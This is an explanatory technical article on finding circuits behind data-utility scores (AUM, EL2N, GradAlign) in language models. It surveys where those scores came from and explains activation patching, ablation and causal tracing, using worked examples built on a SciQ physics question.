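# Finding the circuits behind data-utility signals in language models

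## Circuits, training data and the causal question

A data-utility signal is a number that measures how useful one training example is for training a given language model. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, trained a small language model on SciQ, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, and scored every question. One question asks what long-distance runners conserve by keeping their velocity constant, and offers pressure, momentum, fuel and energy as answers. The correct answer is energy, and the question was among the 15 percent on which the model was most wrong early in training. The model may have been wrong because constant velocity also means constant momentum, which makes momentum a tempting answer. But this guess about the wording doesn't show which parts of the model, if any, make the question hard, easy or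 worth training on.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained network produce its behaviour. Researchers usually explain this behaviour in terms of circuits, which are subsets of the model's components and connections that they claim carry out particular computations. A utility circuit would be one that produces a data-utility signal. Whether utility circuits exist, and what evidence would show that they do, is a relatively new question that requires some technical concepts to state precisely.

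### The model as a graph

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives the runners question, the four options and an instruction to reply with one letter as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts the next one. To do this, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The logit margin is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. A margin of 2 makes D, the right answer, about 7.4 times as probable as its nearest rival, and a negative margin means the model picks a wrong letter. A forward pass is one computation from input tokens to logits with the model's weights fixed.

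Between input and logits, each token position carries a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding (the vector the model stores for that token) and runs through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron, also known as a feed-forward network). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update in two steps, leaving out some rescaling operations for simplicity:

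x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each block adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the output of every block. This is why it makes sense to ask how much one component contributed to a prediction.

The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. At each position, a head computes query, key and value vectors. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The values carry the information, and the queries and keys determine how much comes from each position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as gathering information from the residual streams of the positions up to the current one and writing the result into the current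 stream. An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector at that position into a larger one, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back.

The model's computation can be drawn as a graph in which each node is an attention head or an MLP layer, and each edge is the path by which one node's output enters another's input. Lee and colleagues use Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers of 12 heads each. Counting the input embedding as one more node gives 28 × 13 + 1 = 365 nodes. They also report 84,715 edges, which follows from the architecture. If the layers are numbered from 0, there are 1 + 13n outputs before layer n, and each of them enters 12 query inputs, 2 key inputs and 2 value inputs, since the 12 heads share two sets of keys and values. Over all layers that makes 79,072 edges. The MLPs take in the same earlier outputs plus those of the 12 heads in their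 own layer, which adds 5,278 edges, and the final logits take in the outputs of all 365 nodes, which adds another 365.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, another survey, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that its parts jointly contribute to a particular computation or behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph that is sufficient to produce the behaviour. This second definition is stricter, because a set of edges can contribute to a behaviour without being able to produce it alone.

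*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) traces how Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, gets from the correct option to its letter in multiple-choice questions. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct option to the last position. "Correct letter" heads use that information to select the letter, with help from MLPs, and then raise its logit.

### Training, and three signals

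Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its general training, usually on a smaller set of examples of one kind. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For the runners question, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to D. The loss is about 1.39 at a probability of 0.25, which is a blind guess among four letters, and about 0.11 at 0.9. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A training step computes the gradient for a batch of examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning therefore produces a long series of slightly different models, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of one of them.

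Lee and colleagues work with three data-utility signals. Learnability is how steadily the model comes to prefer the right answer during training. They measure it with AUM (area under the margin), which is the average logit margin over the training run. Challenge is how large the model's error on an example still is early in training, and they measure it with EL2N (error L2-norm) at an early checkpoint. Alignment is how closely the direction of an example's gradient matches that of the gradient of a validation loss (the loss on questions held back from training), and they measure it with GradAlign.

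"Alignment" is a confusing term here because it means only agreement between gradients, while in writing on AI safety it usually refers to whether a system's behavior matches human intentions or values. If the validation set consisted of insults, the best-aligned examples would be those that trained the model to insult people.

### Why a training signal is a harder target

A single forward pass contains everything needed to explain why Chinchilla chose B on a multiple-choice question: the input, the weights, and the activations, which are the values that the components compute. An experimenter can switch off an attention head, run the same input again and see whether the letter changes. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods of circuit discovery find the graph responsible for one specific token, and have trouble with behaviour that unfolds over many. Multiple-choice questions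 suit these methods well because the answer is one token long.

Learnability depends on the training run, not on any one forward pass. AUM uses the logits at every recorded step of training, and the weights at each step depend on which other examples the model has already seen and in what order. Training on the same data in a different order may well give the runners question a different score. EL2N is closer to an ordinary output because, at a given checkpoint, it depends only on the model's probabilities and the right answer, though the checkpoint itself is the product of a particular run. GradAlign also needs a single checkpoint, but it requires a backward pass (the computation that yields the gradient) and a choice of validation set as well.

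Researchers calculate these numbers from outside, and the model never has to compute them itself. "The circuit that produces learnability" can therefore refer at most to components whose activity over the course of training affects the score, which is not quite the sense of "circuit" in "the circuit that picks the letter".

In *Position*, which argues for studying training as well as finished models, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in general terms, between why a model gave a certain output and why it developed the behaviour. Most circuit analysis addresses the first question, for a single model and often a single checkpoint. They criticise a similar confusion in data attribution, the attempt to find which training examples are responsible for a behaviour, where papers often conflate two kinds of method. Some methods estimate what would happen if one reshuffled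 the data and retrained, while others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected that specific model. Data-utility signals are open to the same confusion, since a learnability score from one run is evidence only about that run until someone repeats it with another random seed.

A further difficulty, probably the most serious for this subject, is that AUM and EL2N both depend on the model's answers. If an experimenter disabled Chinchilla's correct letter heads, the model would have trouble naming the right letter for any question, assuming those heads do what the circuit analysis suggests. Margins would shrink on easy and hard questions alike, and the scores would no longer separate the two. The heads help the model answer, and they affect learnability only because a model that cannot answer cannot show a steady preference for the right answer. The experimenter could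 still mistake them for the part of the model responsible for learnability. GradAlign has the same problem, since the gradient of the loss passes back through the same components.

So a circuit may affect the signal only through the model's ability to answer, and measuring the signal alone cannot rule this out. The search for circuits can worsen this problem. It needs a target that is differentiable with respect to the activations, which the three scores are not, so Lee and colleagues instead use the logit margin, which measures how well the model answers.

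### Correlated, needed, specific

It helps to keep apart three claims that one might make about a component and a signal.

The weakest claim is that the component's activity correlates with the signal. A common tool for finding such correlations is the linear probe, a simple model that predicts some property from a network's activations. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can predict a problem's difficulty from both shallow and deep layers, and that the shallow-layer probes carry over well from one language to another. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) examines single attention heads. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, heads 10 to 13 respond to easy problems and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to difficult ones. After distillation (training on the outputs of another model), the pattern in heads 10 to 13 reversed,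 and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct showed no clear pattern. These results make it likely that information about difficulty is present in the activations. They don't establish whether the model uses that information, or whether "difficulty" in this sense is closely related to a score like EL2N.

Class-selective neurons in image classifiers show how far correlation can mislead. These neurons respond strongly to one class of object, and for a time they seemed useful for explaining how the networks work. Their activity tracked the classes very well, but the finished network did not need this selectivity. According to Biderman and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that it damaged the network's performance, and later work explained it as a leftover of early training.

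A component is necessary for a signal if disabling it makes the signal worse. Testing this requires an intervention, because correlation isn't enough. Ablation removes the component's contribution, while activation patching replaces its activation with one from another run. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of performance lost under ablation. They recommend a comparison with random components of the same size, because almost any damage lowers performance somewhat. The test takes a lot of compute for learnability because AUM can only be measured over a training run, so the experimenter has to do a full new run with the component disabled throughout.

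A component can be necessary for a signal without being specific to it. The input embedding is necessary for every signal anyone could define, and a few central heads and MLPs very likely are too. A utility circuit would also have to be specific, meaning that intervening on it changes the signal it is said to produce and leaves others largely intact. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If disabling a circuit lowers the target and each of two controls by 40 percent, the ratio is one third, as expected from indiscriminate damage. If the target still falls by 40 percent but the controls fall by only 2 percent each, the ratio is about 0.91. The ratio does not measure the size of the effect, however, so a component with a tiny effect on the target and none elsewhere would get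 a perfect score.

The most informative control for a utility circuit is the model's accuracy. The other utility signals are worse controls because an example with a large margin has a small error almost by definition, and no circuit could be expected to change learnability much without also changing challenge. A convincing experiment would change how learnable the runners question is relative to other questions while leaving the model's accuracy about the same.

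### Two lines of work

Research on scoring training data developed largely separately from causal research on circuits. People who select data wanted better models with less training and were satisfied if a score worked. Circuit researchers mostly studied finished models on narrow tasks.

The two lines of research meet from late 2025. *CircuitSeer* (2025) and *AIR* (2025) use attention heads that matter for reasoning to choose training data. *From Insight to Action* (2026) does something similar with features, which are patterns in the activations that an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder separates out. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) work in the opposite direction, tracing a head back to the training examples that gave rise to it. Lee and colleagues (August 2026) address the question most directly by looking for circuits behind learnability, challenge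 and alignment themselves. They then use those circuits to steer a model while it writes new training questions.

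## Scores for the usefulness of a training example, 2020 to 2026

Separate groups of researchers developed AUM to find wrong labels in image datasets, EL2N to shrink image datasets that were larger than necessary, and GradAlign to handle unreliable problems in reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues brought the three scores together, with some changes to each. The scores' origins matter because if a score's low values are good at identifying mistakes, its high values are not necessarily meaningful.

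### Margins and wrong labels

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, wanted to clean image datasets automatically. Suppose a photograph of a bird carries the label "dog". Each time the network trains on this photograph, the update raises its dog logit. But updates from correctly labelled birds raise its bird logit, because the photograph looks like them. The network may eventually learn the wrong label by heart, but for most of training the bird logit is higher. So they average the margin over the run:

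AUM = (1/T) × Σ_t [ z_y(t) − max_{j≠y} z_j(t) ]

Here z_y(t) is the logit of the labelled answer at epoch t (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the z_j(t) are the logits of the other answers, and T is the number of epochs. Lee and colleagues average over recorded training steps instead of epochs. Computing the score takes a whole training run but little more, since one only has to save the logits.

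A low AUM doesn't prove that a label is wrong. When Pleiss and colleagues gave 40 percent of the images in CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) a wrong label, up to 40 percent of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM. To find a better cut-off than zero, they move some training images into an invented extra class. Every label in that class is wrong by construction, so the AUMs of these images show what values to expect from wrong labels in that dataset. They then discard every other image whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile for the extra class. On WebVision50, a set of images from the web, this filtering removed 17 percent of the training data and lowered test error by 1.6 percentage points.

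The method uses only the low end of the AUM scale. Pleiss and colleagues assume that correctly labeled images help, whether easy or hard, and they don't claim that an image with an AUM of 5 is more useful than one with an AUM of 2. Lee and colleagues treat the whole scale as a measure of learnability. Their model answers 50 to 60 percent of SciQ questions correctly before fine-tuning, so it probably had little left to learn from many of the questions with the highest AUM.

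### EL2N and the size of the error

In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) studied how much of an image dataset can be thrown away before training, and how early one can tell which part. Removing an example from a training step changes the speed at which the loss on any other example falls by at most a constant times the length of the removed example's gradient. An example with a short gradient therefore can't matter much at that step, but one with a long gradient may not matter much either, because long gradients can cancel each other out. They define an example's GraNd score as the expected length of its gradient over runs with different random starting weights.

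EL2N is a cheaper approximation to GraNd. Write p for the vector of predicted probabilities and y for the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the logits is exactly p − y. If the logits' own gradients with respect to the weights are roughly orthogonal and of similar size, the length of the full gradient is roughly proportional to the length of p − y:

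EL2N = ‖p − y‖ = √( Σ_k (p_k − y_k)² )

This needs one early checkpoint, one forward pass and the label, but no backward pass. For a question with four options where D is right, it takes these values:

| Model's prediction | A | B | C | D | EL2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Torn between B and D | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| Uniform guess | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.866 |
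| Leaning towards B | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.061 |
| Confident and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.414 |

For the uniform guess, the error vector is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75). The squares of its entries add up to 0.75, so EL2N is √0.75, or about 0.866. The uniform guess and the lean towards B give D the same probability, and so the same loss, but EL2N is higher when the rest of the probability is concentrated on one wrong answer.

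Paul and colleagues computed EL2N a few epochs into training, dropped the images with the lowest scores and trained new networks on the rest. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, dropping half the images slightly improved test accuracy. On the harder CIFAR-100, they could drop about a quarter with little or no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply when they kept only a small set of the highest-scoring images. They suspect that this set left out whole types of image.

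They averaged every score over ten independent training runs, and scores from a single network did not work as well. Lee and colleagues' formula uses one early checkpoint and does not average over runs, so their challenge scores may contain a good deal of noise from that particular run.

In *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, Kirsch (2023) finds that Paul and colleagues' results reproduce overall, except for their claim that GraNd scores work even before any training. That claim rested on a bug in a software library. Paul and colleagues have since corrected their paper, and the correction doesn't affect the EL2N results.

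### Why the two scores move in opposite directions

In the question about long-distance runners, energy (D) is the right answer and momentum (B) is the tempting one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logits for A, B, C and D at the first recorded step are 0, 2, 1 and 1. The margin is 1 − 2 = −1. The probabilities over the four letters are about 0.07, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.20, which gives an EL2N of 0.99. At the next two recorded steps, D's logit is the highest, and the margin is 0.5 and then 2. The AUM is (−1 + 0.5 + 2)/3 = 0.5.

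If the right answer to an easy question has a logit of 4 at the first step and the others have 0, the question's EL2N is about 0.06. If its margins over the run are 4, 5 and 6, its AUM is 5. So the easier question has the higher AUM and the lower EL2N.

When only two answers have any appreciable probability, one can write the relation down exactly. At a given checkpoint with margin m,

EL2N = √2 / (1 + e^m)

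which is 1.25 at a margin of −2, 0.71 at 0 and 0.17 at 2. As the margin goes up, the error has to go down. With four live options the margin no longer fixes EL2N exactly (a four-way tie gives 0.866 and a two-way tie 0.707, both at a margin of zero), but the tendency remains.

The scores can still diverge, mainly because AUM covers the whole training run and EL2N covers only the beginning. The runners question in this example has a high early error but ends up with a positive AUM. The scales also differ, since EL2N can't exceed 1.414 and is close to zero for every easy question, whereas AUM has no upper limit and still ranks easy questions by the size of their margins.

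### Gradients that agree with a target

AUM and EL2N do not depend on what the model is for. A question on heraldry and one on friction can have the same scores, even if the aim is a model that is good at physics. To account for the aim, one can compare an example's gradient with the gradient of the loss on a validation set.

The idea goes back to TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced to measure how much a training example contributed to a particular prediction. Let w be the model's weights, g the gradient of the loss on the training example, and v the gradient of the validation loss, both at w. A plain gradient step on the example changes the weights by −ηg, where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number. For any small change d in the weights, the validation loss changes by about v · d: one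 multiplies the change in each weight by the slope of the loss in that weight, and adds up the results. Putting −ηg in place of d gives

L_val(w − ηg) ≈ L_val(w) − η (g · v)

The step lowers the validation loss if the inner product g · v is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. This holds for a small enough step, because the terms the approximation leaves out are of order η².

Suppose a model has two weights, a training example has gradient g = (2, −1), and the validation loss has gradient v = (1, 1), so g · v = 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, training on the example moves the weights by (−0.2, 0.1) and changes the validation loss by about −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. An example with gradient (1, −3) has an inner product of −2 with v, and a step at the same learning rate raises the loss by about 0.2. Garima and colleagues tested this approximation on a small network for handwritten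 digits and found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

In its ideal form, TracIn adds up these contributions over every step at which the model trained on the example. That would require replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses only a few saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that this may make the estimate less accurate. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that the ideal version also assumes plain gradient descent on one example at a time, which is far too slow for real training. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) mentions that a few outlying examples have very large gradients, which leads TracIn to overestimate their influence.

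*LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) adapted TracIn to choosing data for language models. The aim was to select, from about 270,000 examples of instructions with answers, those that would help most with a given skill, using only a handful of examples of that skill as the target. Two parts of the formula had to change. Language models usually train with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to past gradients, so LESS replaces g with Adam's step. The inner product also favoured short answers, because an answer's gradient is an average over its tokens and longer answers tend to have smaller gradients. This bias made the resulting models markedly worse.

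For this reason LESS uses cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The gradients (2, −1) and (0.5, 0.5) both have an inner product of 1 with (1, 1), but their cosines are 0.32 and 1.

LESS is also circular, because its scores depend on checkpoints and the checkpoints depend on the data used for training. Xia and colleagues deal with this by first training briefly on a random 5 percent of the data. They then select the highest-scoring 5 percent, and training on that selection often beat training on the full dataset.

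*GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts at a problem, a judge rewards those with the right final answer, and the update makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Because the gradient comes from the model's own attempts, it changes as the model changes. The method computes the average gradient on a small, trusted validation set, ranks the candidate problems by the cosine between their gradients and this average, trains on the top of the ranking, and then repeats the procedure with the updated model. This adds about 65 percent to the computation and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, depends on a validation set that represents the intended task.

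The score that Lee and colleagues call GradAlign is simpler:

GradAlign = ∇ℓ(x, y) · ∇L_val

This GradAlign score uses the ordinary supervised loss, a single checkpoint, and an inner product instead of a cosine, which makes it closer to one term of TracIn than to the original GradAlign method. Yang and colleagues found that the cosine worked better than the inner product when many rewards were random. The inner product also makes the score depend on how challenging a question is for the model. If the model answers correctly with near certainty, the error p − y is close to zero, so the gradient is usually short and the inner product is small whatever the gradient's direction. The highest and lowest scores will therefore tend to go to questions on which the model still makes sizeable errors.

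### Learnable, worth learning, and not yet learnt

The division into three kinds of usefulness comes from Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, whose full title continues "Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt". They select data during training: at each step they draw a large batch at random, score every example in it, and train on the best tenth. Their score, the reducible holdout loss (RHO-LOSS), is the difference between two losses on the same example:

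RHO-LOSS = loss of the current model − loss of a model trained only on separate holdout data

Suppose the current model has a loss of 2.0 on a question. If the holdout model has a loss of 0.4, the score is 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6, and other data evidently contain the information needed to answer the question. If the answer key is wrong, the holdout model might have a loss of 3.0, which gives a score of −1.0. A question that both models answer well, with losses of 0.1, scores zero. Outliers, which resemble little else in the data, also get a low score because the holdout model does badly on them.

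Mindermann and colleagues combine two losses into one number. The current model's loss shows whether an example is not yet learnt, and the holdout loss covers whether it is learnable and worth learning. Lee and colleagues score these three properties separately, using EL2N for "not yet learnt", AUM for "learnable" and GradAlign for "worth learning".

Separate scores make it possible to look for separate circuits, but AUM is a weaker test of learnability than a holdout model, which has never trained on the example. AUM comes from a model that has trained on the example, and the margin for a wrong answer rises as the model memorizes that answer. Pleiss and colleagues stop training roughly halfway to limit this effect, whereas Lee and colleagues fine-tune for five epochs.

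*No Train No Gain* (2023), which retested RHO-LOSS on transformer language models, lists three sources of extra computation: training the holdout model, running it once over the whole training set, and scoring each large batch. Its comparisons count only the scoring against the training budget, on the grounds that the computation for the other two can be spread over many runs.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

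EL2N measures the distance between the model's prediction and the label, whether or not the label is correct. A high score may come from a question that the model gets wrong and could learn a lot from, or from one that the model gets right but whose label is wrong. The two cases can look identical from a single checkpoint.

To test how much this matters, Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained networks on a window that always held 40 percent of the images, sliding it from the easy end towards the hard end. Accuracy rose as the images became harder, until the window reached the highest scores. The best window left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images. When they gave 10 percent of the images a random label, the best window left out more.

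Gradient length is ambiguous in the same way. Garima and colleagues found wrong labels by computing the TracIn influence of each example on itself, which amounts to the sum of its squared gradient lengths. When they changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, more than 80 percent of the wrong labels were in the top fifth of examples ranked by this score. Paul and colleagues used GraNd, which is the same quantity without the square, to find the examples most worth keeping. Whether a long gradient indicates a wrong label or a useful example depends mainly on how many wrong labels the dataset contains.

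Choosing training examples by a poor score can give lower accuracy than choosing them at random. When Mindermann and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the labels wrong, choosing the examples with the highest loss gave a final accuracy of 28 percent, compared with 85 percent for random choice and 91 percent for RHO-LOSS.

However, a wrong label doesn't always produce a high EL2N. If the answer key for the runners question had listed momentum by mistake and the logits had followed the same path as before, EL2N at the first step would be only 0.55, compared with 0.99 under the correct key, because the model initially favours momentum. The margins for momentum would be 1, −0.5 and −2, giving an AUM of −0.5. The early score would make the mislabelled question look easier than the correctly labelled one, and the problem would appear only later in the run. This is a good reason to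 use AUM and EL2N together, as Paul and colleagues suggest.

Some questions are ambiguous, which makes them neither clearly hard nor clearly mislabelled. A careful physicist might defend momentum as an answer to the runners question, for example. Mindermann and colleagues count both ambiguous and wrong labels as noise. On that view, part of this question's high challenge score may reflect a flaw in the question.

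### How well the scores work on language

Most of this evidence concerns images. Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023) note in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling* that this is true of the field as a whole. They tested a range of such scores on SNLI, a dataset for classifying the logical relation between two sentences, and in many cases could fine-tune models on roughly half of the data with no loss of performance. *When Less is More* (2023) applies data pruning to pretraining large language models, where the label is just the next token of the text.

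Mindermann and colleagues included two language datasets, and choosing difficult examples, those with the highest loss, was faster than random choice on only one of them. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, choosing the highest-loss examples reached 75 percent accuracy in 8 epochs, compared with 34 for random choice. On SST-2, where the task is to judge sentiment, it took 8 epochs to reach 82.5 percent, compared with one for random choice. RHO-LOSS was at least as fast as either method on both datasets.

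In reinforcement learning, a problem's difficulty is usually measured by the share of the model's attempts that succeed. A 2025 method by Sun and colleagues selects problems for which this share is closest to 50 percent. Yang and colleagues tested it on mathematics problems after replacing the rewards for half of them with coin flips. Coin flips produce a success rate of about 50 percent, so these worthless problems made up 82 percent of the method's first selection. The resulting model averaged 15.2 percent on the test problems, compared with 37.2 percent for random selection and 44.4 percent for GradAlign. Corrupted problems made up 18 percent of GradAlign's first selection.

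Selecting problems by difficulty can also miss good ones. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues wanted to improve a model at an arithmetic game that made up about 12 percent of the available data. The model rarely solved these problems at first, so they made up only 8 percent of the first selection under the 50 percent rule, compared with 93 percent under GradAlign. The model trained on the rule's selections then scored 15.2 percent on the game, and the one trained on GradAlign's scored 34.0 percent.

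Yang and colleagues built these settings to show where difficulty fails, and GradAlign's advantage shrinks on more ordinary data. With a large collection of problems from the web, GradAlign averaged 47.1 percent across several tests, compared with 45.0 percent for random selection. Random selection is a strong baseline elsewhere too. When Lee and colleagues filtered SciQ by the three raw scores, none of the scores beat it.

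## Activation patching and ablation, 2020 to 2024

Finding which attention heads or MLPs are responsible for a data-utility signal requires changing a component and measuring what happens. The methods for this come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step.

### Indirect effects

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, uses the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The drug's indirect effect is the part that works through the aspirin. To isolate it, Pearl proposes withholding the drug and giving each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken if they had taken the drug. Holding everyone's aspirin constant would leave only the direct effect.

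In a language model, the input takes the place of the drug and a component takes the place of the aspirin. Let Y(x) be some measure of the output on input x, and let C(x′) be the value that component C has on another input x′. The indirect effect through C is

IE = Y(x, with C set to C(x′)) − Y(x)

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that one can run the same model on the same text under any intervention, which makes this quantity easy to measure in a network. It is hard to measure in patients, because nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment.

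They applied the idea to gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent. With "man" in place of "nurse", it gave "she" 2.4 percent and "he" 31.5 percent. To find the attention heads responsible for such differences, they took sentences like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and saved the heads' attention weights. They then ran the original sentence again, replacing some of its attention weights with the saved ones. In GPT-2 small, changing 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as changing all of them.

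### One patching experiment

Activation patching applies this procedure to one component after another. In the runners question, we can suppose that training has raised the margin of D (energy) over B (momentum) to 3. The numbers are again invented.

1. In the clean run, the model receives the original question, and the margin of D over B is 3. The experimenter saves the output of every head and MLP.
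2. In the corrupted run, the words "momentum" and "energy" change places, so B is now the right answer. The margin of D over B is −1.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the corrupted question again, but the experimenter overwrites one head's output with its saved value from the clean run. Everything downstream of the head recomputes as usual. The margin of D over B is now 1.

The indirect effect through this head is 1 − (−1) = 2. To compare heads across questions, one usually divides by the whole difference between the clean and corrupted runs:

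recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 1/2

A recovery of 1 means the patch restores the full clean margin, and 0 means it changes nothing. Repeating the third step for all 336 heads and 28 MLPs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct shows where the model handles the difference between the two questions.

The head in this example accounts for half of that difference, not half of the model's ability to answer. A component that processes the instruction to reply with one letter behaves the same way in both runs, so patching it has no effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that process who the person is, but not those that determine that the answer is a country.

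The result also depends on the output measure. If only B and D have appreciable probability, D's probability is 0.95 in the clean run, 0.27 in the corrupted run and 0.73 in the patched run, so the recovery is 0.68 instead of 0.5. If the measure is whether the model picks D, the recovery is complete. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the difference between two logits most, because components add their contributions to the logits, and a moderate contribution shows up even if it doesn't change the answer.

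Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. In one experiment in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), the right answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. No patch could lower it by more than that, so the experiment did not detect a head known to hurt performance.

The logit difference can also mislead, showing recovery when a patch has restored no information about the answer. If a patch damages the model so badly that B and D have equal logits, the margin is 0 and the recovery is (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. This matters for utility circuits because Lee and colleagues search for them using the logit margin.

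### Restoring and corrupting

The experiment on the runners question restores a clean value in a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. The reverse, which they call noising, puts a corrupted value into a clean run and need not involve random noise. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

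If the model added up separate contributions, the two tests would agree. Corrupting the head would lower the margin from 3 to 1, losing the same 2 points that restoring it gained. But components also depend on each other. Suppose the margin is either 3 or −1, depending on two components, P and Q. In an AND arrangement, the margin is 3 only if both have their clean values, while in an OR arrangement, one clean value is enough.

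| Run | Margin, P AND Q | Margin, P OR Q |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted | −1 | −1 |
| Corrupted, with P restored | −1 | 3 |
| Clean, with P corrupted | −1 | 3 |

In the AND arrangement, restoring P has no effect because Q is still corrupted, while corrupting P removes the whole margin. In the OR arrangement, restoring P is enough to recover the answer, and corrupting it has no effect because Q alone is enough to produce the answer. A search that only restores single components would miss both P and Q in the first case, and one that only corrupts them would miss both in the second. The AND arrangement is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, that if restoring an activation leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information lies elsewhere.

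Sufficiency in this sense also may not reveal how the model arrived at an answer, since restoring one component late in the model can bring back the full answer. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a small circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Corrupting shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Restoring identifies only the neuron as sufficient, because its clean value already includes the effect of the head's output.

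### Replacement values

An ablation replaces a component's output with another value, and the simplest choice is zero. But suppose an MLP adds between 9 and 11 to some direction of the residual stream on every input, and later layers have adapted to a value of about 10. Setting this contribution to zero changes the stream by about 10, even if only the variation between 9 and 11 matters for the behaviour under study. Setting it to its mean over a dataset changes the stream by at most 1. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation.

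A component's mean activation may still be a value that it never has on any actual input. Resampling avoids this by using the component's activation from another input. But a random input differs from the original in topic, length, grammar and answer, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

A matched counterfactual text differs from the original in only one respect. For "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using an Italian version to locate the components that register the language, and "The Louvre is in" to locate those that deal with the landmark. They also suggest changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" to locate the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls. They recommend patching with such texts over ablation in most situations.

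It can be hard to find a matched text with the same number of tokens. Researchers can instead corrupt the run without a second text by adding Gaussian noise (random numbers) to the embeddings of the key words. But according to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than researchers originally used.

### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known use of noise is in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to find where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. Their method, causal tracing, follows the three runs of the patching experiment. As *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it, researchers record the probability of the right answer in the first run, add noise to the tokens of the subject ("The Eiffel Tower") in the second, and then repeat the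 noisy run with the clean state restored at one token and one layer. A later variant holds the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, which shows how much of the recovery comes from attention.

Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at the last token of the subject. They tested this with ROME, which rewrites an MLP's weights to change a single fact. In GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer model they studied most closely, the edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best at layer 18. This gives their conclusion some support, but a fact may be easy to overwrite at a layer other than the one where the model stores it.

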